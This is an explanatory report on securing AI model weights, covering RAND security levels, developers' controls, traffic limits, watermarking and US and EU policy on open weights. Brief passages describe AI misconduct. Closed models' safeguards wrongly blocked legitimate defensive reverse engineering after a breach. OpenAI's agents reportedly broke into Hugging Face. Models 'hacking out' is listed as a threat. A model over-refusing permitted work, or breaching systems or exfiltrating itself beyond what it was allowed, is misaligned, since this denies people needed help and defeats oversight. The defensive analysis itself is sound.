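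RAND sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. It included an attack if someone had demonstrably used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. The experts scored each attack's feasibility for each class from 1 to 5 and discussed the results in workshops. The published scores are rough averages. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks, and RAND set aside opinions that known cases contradicted.

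Each score describes a single operation against an average technology company with basic security. Repeated attempts improve the attacker's odds. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, then

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

so a 5% chance grows to 64% over 20 attempts.

The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about break-ins, spying and what the strongest states can do. RAND thinks its scores may be too low, partly because many of the national security experts said that most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public, a claim outsiders can't check.

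### Ways to steal weights

RAND groups the 38 attacks into nine categories. The table gives one example of each.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Using a software flaw that its maker doesn't know about (a "zero-day") |
| Compromised credentials | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Flaws in access control | Breaking the encryption that protects logins |
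| Bypassing the main security system | Finding a second, less secure copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Picking up signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | Breaking into a building |
| Supply chain | Tampering with software the company uses |
| Human intelligence | Bribing an employee or placing a spy as a job candidate |

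Eight of the attacks are probably infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for one or both of the stronger ones, so a company that prepares only for criminals could overlook them. Strong defences in one category don't make up for weak ones in another. For example, excellent passwords don't protect a copy of the weights that an engineer has left on an unprotected server.

### The five security levels

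RAND's security levels (SL1 to SL5) correspond to the five classes of attacker. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy monitored |
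| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Software that lets staff use a model without copying it |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Protected hardware, fixed limits on output rate |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. If each layer failed 30% of the time, an attacker would get through two layers 9% of the time, four layers 0.8% of the time and eight layers 0.007% of the time. These figures hold only if the layers fail independently. An administrator who controls several layers, or a flaw in software they share, could defeat them at once.

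RAND offers the levels as benchmarks, not a formal standard. The experts mostly agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND therefore defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most operations by those states.

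In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was impossible at the time and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. The newsletter article *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn the level into a standard companies can adopt. It adds that security teams at AI companies want better protection but are trying not to slow development.

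### The levels that developers have reached

In *Security*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that no public source confirmed it.

The most detailed account from a developer is Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). On Anthropic's own scale, ASL-3 security should stop most attackers from stealing weights. The company introduced this level of security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. According to the report, the security included more than 100 controls. At the time, 5.2% of the company's employees worked in security or related roles,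 just above the 5% minimum it had expected to need.

ASL-3 resembles SL3 but covers fewer insiders. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated" insiders. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because it covers anyone, whatever their skill, who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. These are the employees best placed to steal a model, and RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders. According to its policy changelog, Anthropic widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

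Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), mentions SL4 only as a recommendation for the whole industry. It recommends roughly that level for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic doesn't promise to reach SL4 on its own. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, earlier versions said the company should introduce stricter safeguards, including ones against weight theft, if a model passed a certain level of capability.

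Anthropic's reason for the change is that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This argument is only partly convincing for weight theft. Securing one company's weights achieves little if a thief can get an equally capable model elsewhere, but it does help while that company is ahead, which is when theft is most tempting.

Other developers published similar plans in 2025. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 used RAND's scale, recommending security in line with SL2 for models that could significantly help poorly resourced people cause mass casualties, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required stronger security for more capable models and listed types of control, but didn't tie them to RAND's levels. Meta publishes the weights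 of some of its models, and protecting those weights from theft is pointless after release. Its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 said the company would not release a model it judged to be high-risk and would limit access to a core research team.

All these documents describe a company's own plans or work. Anthropic reports that outside auditors suggested important improvements to its early ASL-3 design. It also holds several security certificates and hires people to attack its systems. A certificate is some evidence of good security because it shows that a company follows certain procedures, but it doesn't show that a skilled team tried and failed to steal the weights.

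Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, raised the theft of model weights in letters dated 30 September 2026. A developer could tell Congress how many people have access to its weights, which class of attacker its outside testers imitated and whether those testers succeeded, without helping attackers.

### Fewer people and machines with access

A thief who steals an employee's login gains that employee's access, so reducing access protects against both outsiders and staff. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how far to reduce it. Some thought weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number of people with access to perhaps a few tens. Others considered this unnecessary or impractical. As a compromise, RAND suggests giving researchers software that lets them run or adjust a model without reading out its weights.

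Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April 2026, after Anthropic decided that its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that hold weights. It also retired old systems, isolated tasks more strictly from each other and required internal services to verify each other's identity. About 150 product engineers temporarily moved to security, reliability and privacy work.

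Protecting weights from AI agents matters as much as protecting them from employees. Anthropic now runs many AI agents internally, and it lists its own models "hacking out" among the threats it has to defend against. An agent with access to the weights can act much faster than an employee, and an outsider might take control of it.

Monitoring is supposed to catch misuse by people who still have access, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's own document, notes that some of this monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. According to the same post, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only and sells Fable 5 more widely with stricter filters, but the two have identical weights. Because the filters run separately, a thief who took Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5.

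### Approval by two people and insider risk

At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Access then expires automatically. These controls stop someone who has compromised a single account, and make it harder for a dishonest employee to act alone. They are weaker when two people work together, or when a colleague approves requests without reading them.

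Companies also look for signs of trouble among their own staff. RAND recommends an insider-threat programme at SL3 and a more advanced one, with occasional tests of employees' integrity, at SL4. In 2024 Anthropic planned to set out fake model weights as bait, since nobody with a legitimate task would open them. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic aims to have central records of all critical development work by January 2027 and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people or other AI systems. The records would also be valuable to a spy, so they need protection too.

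Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic until September 2026, told a podcast host he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies were already inside both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. The article gives no evidence for this. Coxon also says that AI companies vet new employees much less thoroughly than defence contractors do, and he wants mandatory background checks. The case for better vetting doesn't depend on whether he is right about the spies, because RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

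### Hardware protection and isolation

Encryption protects weights on a disk, but a processor normally has to decrypt them before it can use them. An intruder who controls the machine at that moment can copy them from memory. Confidential computing reduces this risk:

1. The weights arrive at the machine encrypted.
2. The chip proves to a separate key server that it is genuine and is running approved software.
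3. The key server releases the key to a protected area of the chip.
4. The chip decrypts and uses the weights there, and the rest of the machine sees only encrypted data.

This mainly protects against a compromised operating system or a dishonest administrator at a cloud host. It still requires trust in the chip's maker and the approved software. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it as the next step, although in mid-2024 they did not consider it ready for everyday use. RAND includes it in SL4.

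A stricter approach keeps weights on a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND makes an exception for models in public use, which have to receive customers' questions. Anthropic said in May 2026 that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible for its work within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main systems under extreme security, largely to measure how much the security would reduce productivity. It now plans to run some models for users in isolated environments in the near future. The prototypes didn't concentrate on physical security, but Anthropic has since added data-centre security to a list of improvements that it wants mostly finished by July 2027.

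Anthropic also built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. It is meant to detect tampering, but it could also make it harder to smuggle out other data disguised as answers. While building it, the company began attaching a digital signature to all its internal token traffic. The signatures have helped catch one fault so far, which was harmless.

### Limits on outbound traffic

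Model weights are unusually large for a secret. A password takes a few bytes, whereas a leading model may take terabytes, so a defender can slow down theft by limiting how fast data leaves the network. The minimum transfer time is

time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ limit in bits per second

The table gives the time for a model with a trillion weights at a limit of 10 megabits a second.

| Bits per weight | Size | Transfer time |
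|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 18.5 days |
| 4.5 | 0.56 TB | 5.2 days |
| 2.13 | 0.27 TB | 2.5 days |

A security team that planned around the 16-bit file would expect to have over two weeks to notice a theft, but a thief could take a 4-bit copy in five days. The last row shows 2.13 bits, the precision at which Dadgarnia and colleagues compressed most of Kimi-K2.5 with little loss in mathematics and coding, so a defender should treat a copy at that precision as useful. To allow 14 days for detection, the transfer limit could be 13 megabits a second for the 16-bit file but would have to be below 1.8 for the 2.13-bit copy. Better quantisation methods will lower the limit further.

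A thief would have to make the quantised copy before sending it, and for a model this large that takes enough computing power that monitoring might detect it. But the developer may already have made one, since companies often run quantised models to save money, and some models are in 4-bit form from the start. Defenders therefore have to track quantised copies as carefully as the originals.

The limit also has to cover every place that holds the weights. Ten clusters, each limited to 10 megabits a second, could together send out the 0.56 TB copy in about 12 hours.

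Even a very low network limit only delays theft. At 0.1 megabits a second, the same copy would take about 17 months, but RAND notes that most of the advanced groups behind state-level attacks go undetected for years. A company therefore needs an alarm that adds up unusual traffic over long periods. Network limits also don't stop someone from walking out with a disk, so RAND's higher security levels ban unauthorised devices near the weights.

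RAND's experts argued heatedly over these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Part of the disagreement may come from different ideas of normal use. Answers to users are mostly text, and 10 megabits a second is enough to send roughly 280,000 tokens in that time. Moving training data or a new version of a model between data centres needs far more bandwidth, so a company might have to exempt such transfers, and each exemption would weaken the limit.

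In May 2025, Anthropic described its own limits on outbound traffic as preliminary and expected them to become low enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult. In its August 2026 post, it added that its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, which should stop a program from sending data to an unexpected address. It gave no figure for how much approved traffic can leave.

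### Copies held by customers and cloud hosts

A developer's own security doesn't protect copies on other companies' machines. Miqu, for example, leaked through a customer's employee. If ten hosts each had an independent 2% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 18%.

Anthropic requires partners that run its models to have security equivalent to its own. They must use multifactor login, review code changes, restrict and record access, keep the model separate from other systems, test their defences and guard against insiders. But these controls are harder to check at another company. It is also unclear from Anthropic's definition of insiders whether a cloud host's technician would count as "sophisticated" if they could touch a machine that processes weights but had no permission to read them.

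An incident in 2026 shows how people at suppliers can misuse models without stealing the weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's API. They used several models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which had no filters for biological questions. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider told Anthropic, which contained the problem within 90 minutes. Anthropic reported that no one took any weights.

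### Watermarks and fingerprints

If weights leak, the developer may want to know whose copy it was. One method is to add a different secret pattern to each customer's copy, raising some weights and lowering others by the same tiny amount. If a copy later appears online, the developer subtracts the original weights from it and checks whether the differences match any customer's pattern.

Rounding hides the change to any single weight, but not the pattern as a whole. With evenly spread rounding errors and a pattern covering *n* weights, the match stands out from chance by

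z = √12 × √n × δ ÷ s

standard errors, where *s* is the rounding step. If δ is only one-hundredth of a step and the pattern covers a million weights, *z* is about 35, and chance alone would almost never produce a value above 5. If fine-tuning then adds unrelated changes as large as the rounding errors, *z* falls to about 24. So in theory such a watermark should survive both 4-bit quantisation and ordinary fine-tuning. The calculation assumes that nobody has tried to remove the mark, and a real test could give a worse result.

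In *EmMark* (2024), Zhang and Koushanfar reported that they added watermarks to models they had already quantised and recovered every one without harming the models' performance. Their test doesn't show whether a watermark added to 16-bit weights before quantisation would survive it.

A fingerprint identifies the model itself rather than one customer's copy. The simplest fingerprint is the weights themselves. If the largest weight in each group is about three times the typical size, the weights as a whole would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the originals after 4-bit rounding, while those of an unrelated model would be close to 0. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so it shouldn't hide the connection either.

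This comparison requires the file, but if someone runs a stolen model behind a website, the developer can only ask it questions. Developers could therefore train a model to give an odd answer to a secret question, which researchers also call a fingerprint. Xu and colleagues did this in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) and found that the secret answers survived fine-tuning. Quantisation mostly changes answers the model was already unsure of, so a firmly learned answer has a good chance of surviving that too. Fine-tuning and quantisation would remove a fingerprint only by accident, however, and a host could try to evade detection deliberately. Nasery and colleagues tested this in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) and got past all ten of the methods they attacked while keeping the models useful.

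Even a clear watermark match can only show that a file came from one customer's copy, not whether that customer published it, an employee did or someone stole it. The threat of being traced may discourage customers from sharing weights, and a developer can cut off a careless customer, but it can't recall the file or stop anyone from running it.

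## Laws and policy on released and stolen weights

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general ban on publishing model weights. Existing laws mostly require large developers to protect weights they have not released. In the EU, developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce risks, whether or not they publish the weights. Quantising another company's model almost never creates legal duties. For much of 2026, US officials discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models, but by November they had not done so.

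### The EU's exemption for open models

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the Act. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

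As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and took more than 10²³ operations to train. The provider must write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the Commission's *Article 53* page, the first two duties don't apply to a model with a free and open-source licence if the provider publishes the weights and information on the model's design and use, but the other two still do.

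Many open-weight models fail the licence condition. The Commission rejects licences that allow only research use, charge for commercial use or require a separate licence above a certain number of users. Under Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for example, companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission. A licence may still forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, if the restriction is proportionate.

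The exemption also doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Under *Recital 104*, an open licence is not enough to exempt such a model. By the 6 × weights × tokens estimate, training the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. Kimi K2 has over twice as many weights, but only the 32 billion active at a time count, so training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is capable enough.

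People who led the drafting of the EU's safety code said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties under the EU AI Act.

### Security commitments in the Code of Practice

Providers of models with systemic risk must protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to help them comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary, so a company can refuse to sign, as Meta did, and show compliance in another way.

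Signatories to the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) accept that they will often have to match at least the state of the art. They must decide which attackers to defend against, encrypt unreleased weights, record where every copy is held and guard against insiders. If someone steals the weights, they must send the Commission's AI Office a first report within five days.

The security commitment ends once the developer publishes the weights. It also does not cover any model less capable than one people can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

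METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, offers companies a template for the safety frameworks that such rules require. For unreleased weights, the template includes encryption and limits on internal access (METR, 2025). The November 2025 version draws mainly on the EU code and partly on California's law. METR warns that it does not consider the template state of the art or believe that the template reduces risks to acceptable levels, so a framework can closely follow the wording of the rules and still give weak protection.

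### Whether quantising makes someone a provider

When a developer quantises its own model, the Commission treats the result as part of the same model's "lifecycle", not as a new model. The developer's duties to document the model and, where required, to assess its risks therefore also cover the 4-bit version.

Anyone else who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional circumstances.

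GSQ is among the most demanding post-training methods, so it makes a good test case. It took 68 hours on eight chips for the 70-billion-weight Llama. If each chip does 400 trillion operations a second, the total is

8 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 68 × 3,600 ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁰ operations

Training that model on about 15 trillion tokens took roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations. A third of this is 2.1 × 10²⁴, about 2,700 times what GSQ used. If the modifier can't find or estimate the original figure, the limit becomes a third of 10²³, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. GSQ used less than a fortieth of even the lower limit, and round-to-nearest involves no training.

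So quantising alone almost certainly does not count. Some doubt remains because the underlying test concerns the effect of a change, not the computation used to make it. A 4-bit copy that has lost most of its refusals, or a model fine-tuned on ten harmful examples, may have changed more than the computation suggests. The Commission could treat either as an exception, but nothing in the guidelines suggests that it plans to.

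The Commission justifies its threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how very large modifications will change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of small ones. Providers of open-weight models with systemic risk know that people will quantise their models, so testing 4-bit copies before release would be sensible.

Even a modifier who crossed the threshold would have duties only for the modification. The Act also covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which may exclude hobbyists. Its definitions are poorly suited to leaks. A provider is someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, so a thief who posts stolen weights probably isn't one.

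### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company with modest protections can comply by describing them honestly.

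Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so this provision doesn't require a company to report a theft that has hurt no one. The EU code is much stricter on this point.

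New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so its main duties do not yet bind anyone as of December 2026. Legislators amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report safety incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also covers weight security and incident reporting.

California's law places duties on whoever trained the model, so it does not cover someone who downloads the weights and quantises them. It does apply to a large developer that publishes its weights, because it has no exemption for open models.

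### Federal policy up to 2025

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published a report on open-weight models. The agency concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting them at that time. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew.

The Biden administration issued an export rule in January 2025 that covered advanced chips and, for the first time, model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the rule's exclusion of published weights. A company might have needed permission to send a file to one foreign customer, but not to publish the same file for everyone. The exclusion follows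 from US export law, which generally does not restrict published information.

The rule never took full effect because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it was withdrawing the rule. Two months later, the administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models, partly because they could become global standards, and left developers to decide whether to publish their models.

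### The American debate in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It used what officials call an "is informed" letter, which, according to Lawfare, can impose a licence requirement at once and without public consultation. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. By August it was offering them again.

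The order raised the question of whether a company exports anything when its hosted model answers a question from someone abroad. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this is unsettled. The problem doesn't arise when someone abroad downloads weights, because a file crosses the border. The day after the order, according to Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets any company download and run it.

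In July Moonshot's Kimi K3 approached the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering action, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distilling American models. American companies responded with a public letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged the government not to restrict open weights. It had over 70 signatories in July and more than 270 by 3 August, including Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI.

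### What governments have decided since August

In early August the US administration reportedly exempted American open-weight models from its new safety review of frontier models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) adds that the review is voluntary and that the White House had no plans to publish its rules, so outsiders can't check how far the exemption goes. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees with the companies that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish their models' weights.

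The threatened measures against Chinese developers had not been taken by mid-October. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that none of the companies had been added to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms can supply to foreign organisations, and that there was no comprehensive federal policy on distillation.

In November officials were discussing a milder idea, which would require American companies that use Chinese models, as Airbnb does for some of its customer service, to say so on their websites. The Reuters report, published in the Hindustan Times as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, relies on three unnamed people and says it wasn't clear whether the plan was gaining support. Two committee chairs in the House of Representatives have also opened an investigation into American companies' use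 of Chinese AI.

China may restrict these models before the United States does. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes draft Chinese rules on exporting advanced AI. Their thresholds include 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion weights and a place among the world's top ten models on relevant leaderboards. Kimi K3 exceeds the weight threshold, with 2.8 trillion. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and APIs, so the draft would mainly affect the transfer of the weights. Public consultation was due to end on 15 November.

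### Limits on what governments could restrict

Export controls are poorly suited to weights that are already public. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that they can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A government could, for example, control the chips that developers need to train the next model.

Controlling new releases would be more effective but more disruptive. According to Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, developers would have to verify who was downloading their models, which would end open access. Such controls would also do little about misuse within the United States.

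American courts might also object. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are different, since a training program produces them and people can't read them. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

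### The case for publishing weights

Much independent research depends on having the weights. For example, outsiders with only a chat window could not have measured how quantisation changes a model's internal "refusal direction". The companies argue in their letter that many people examining a model will find flaws that its developer missed, as happens with open-source software. They add that closed models can also fail or be broken into, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

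Customers gain privacy and control because they can run the model on their own machines instead of sending data to its developer. They can also choose between hosts, whose competition pushes prices down towards the cost of computing. Many of the signatories would benefit from this. NVIDIA sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft rents out servers.

A breach in July 2026 supports the argument about defence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company tried to investigate with closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. According to CBS News, the models' safeguards wrongly classified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) identifies the model as GLM-5.2. The case shows that safeguards can obstruct defenders while they are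 responding to an attack. Publishing weights isn't necessarily the only remedy, since a developer could give verified security teams a less restricted version of a closed model.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, believes AI may soon be very dangerous but considers open weights the mildest of the risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen at a leading AI developer, when it is testing a new model or someone with early access makes a mistake.

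### The case against, and Amodei's reply

Critics object mainly that nobody can reverse publication and that users can cheaply strip out a model's refusals.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the letter a few days after it appeared. In his reply, which Anthropic published, he says the company has never advocated a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest concern is that an authoritarian government might build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. That risk does not depend on whether the weights are public, and the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret.

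Misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks is his second concern, and here he thinks open weights may carry more risk than closed models. But banning American businesses from using them would not help, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposes three other measures:

- keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China
- stopping large-scale distillation
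- testing all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for dangerous abilities before release.

He disputes the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily favours defenders. In biology he expects wide access to favour attackers, because a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. Software is more favourable to defenders because one patch can protect every user who installs it. Whether wide access helps defenders therefore probably depends on the field, and neither side has shown that its preferred example is typical.

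Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit commercially from restrictions on its competitors, which is a reason to check its arguments carefully. But Amodei rejects the ban that would help the company most, and he accepts much of the letter, including its points about competition and customers' control.

The practical disagreement is over mandatory testing. If a model fails a test, its developer can add filters if it is closed, but might have to withhold it if it is open-weight. Mandatory testing could therefore prevent some releases even without a ban on open weights. The letter warns against "premature restrictions", which could include such testing. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's agreement.

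Others want to combine openness with checks. *Beyond the Binary* argues that governments should stop treating the choice as simply open or closed. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes protecting leading American developers from competition law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, the developers would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests. The report says that the range of models both strong enough to compete and safe enough to publish may be narrow.

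### The marginal-risk test

A model's ability to explain something dangerous doesn't tell us how much harm its release would cause, because people may be able to find the same information elsewhere. The marginal-risk test, which the NTIA used in 2024, compares two situations:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a procedure. The assessor specifies a threat, then establishes how much of that risk already exists and how well current defences handle it. The assessor then gathers evidence of how much risk the open model adds and how hard the added risk would be to defend against. Showing that an open model can write a phishing email, for instance, is only a first step, because scammers can already write such emails or get them from closed models, and spam filters stop many of them regardless of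 who or what wrote them.

The comparison is difficult because nobody observes what would have happened without the release. Suppose a competitor will publish an equally capable model anyway. Then

added harm ≈ extra harm per month × months until the equivalent appears

A developer that expects to be two months ahead of others can conclude that its own release adds little risk. But if every developer reasons this way, their releases together make dangerous abilities public much sooner.

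The baseline also moves with each release. If each new model raises the risk by 5% over the previous one, the total more than doubles after 15 releases (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08), although no single step looks alarming. Measuring against a fixed starting point would reveal the increase, but it could also lead a government to block a model barely more capable than one already on thousands of computers.

Rare disasters may have no useful record of past cases, so assessors have to rely on experiments and judgement. Underestimating the risk also does more harm than overestimating it, because publication is irreversible. If assessors base their work on the 16-bit model in a data centre, they could overlook the many people who would run a 4-bit copy at home.

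Some rules already compare a model with those that have been released. The EU code exempts models weaker than a published one from its security requirements, and the January 2025 export rule left out closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months. These estimates use different data, and both predate Kimi K3.

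Later statements also suggest a gap of months. Moonshot acknowledges that Kimi K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall, though it claims better results than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2026 that distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's. Moonshot and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in how large the gap appears.

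Researchers usually convert a difference in test scores into time:

lag in months = gap in score ÷ monthly rise in the best closed score

If open models trail closed ones by 6 points on a test, the lag is six months when the best score rises by 1 point a month and three months when it rises by 2. A shorter lag can therefore mean that closed models are improving faster, even if open ones are no closer in ability. Public test scores may also overstate the ability of models trained heavily for those tests, and a model can match the leaders in coding while remaining far behind in biology.

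People with ordinary hardware wait longer to run models that match today's best. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models that could run on a single high-end gaming card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Better quantisation shortens this delay by fitting larger models onto the same card.

If a hosted model shows a dangerous new ability, the lag is roughly how long governments and companies have to prepare before people can run something similar without oversight. A leak of the hosted model's own weights would remove that time.

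### What licences and copyright can do after a leak

A licence is mainly useful against people who accepted it. If an approved researcher or customer posts the weights, the developer can sue them for breach of contract, provided it can identify them. Someone who downloads the file from a torrent has not accepted the licence, so the developer needs another legal basis for suing them.

It is uncertain whether US courts would accept model weights as a copyrighted work. US copyright law protects only works with a human author, and the effort or money spent on making something doesn't earn protection by itself. People write the training program and choose the data, but the program calculates the weights. EU law has a right, separate from copyright, that protects investment in databases, but it is unclear whether this covers weights.

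A copyright claim can still get material removed without a court ruling. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a website that promptly removes material after a valid notice avoids liability for hosting it, so most sites comply, as GitHub did with Meta's request over the LLaMA download script. The person who posted the material can object, and the site then normally restores it after 10 to 14 working days unless the claimant sues. An objection must include the person's name and address, which few people who post leaked weights would want to give.

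Trade secret law fits theft better than copyright law because it doesn't depend on authorship. US law lets a company sue anyone who took a secret or acquired it knowing, or having reason to know, that someone else had stolen it. Courts can order them to stop using it and pay damages. Stealing a trade secret is also a crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken documents about Google's AI chips and data centres, not model weights.

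This protection lasts only while the information is secret. A court can still punish the thief after the weights have spread widely, but stopping later users becomes much harder. Acting quickly helps, particularly if only a few people have the file.

Quantisation makes leaked weights harder to remove. A hosting site can block exact copies of a leaked file by comparing hashes, but a 4-bit copy has a different hash, so the site would have to compare its weights with the original's to recognise it. Legal pressure works best on established companies, which have money to lose and customers who ask where a model came from, and it has little effect on an anonymous user running a copy at home.
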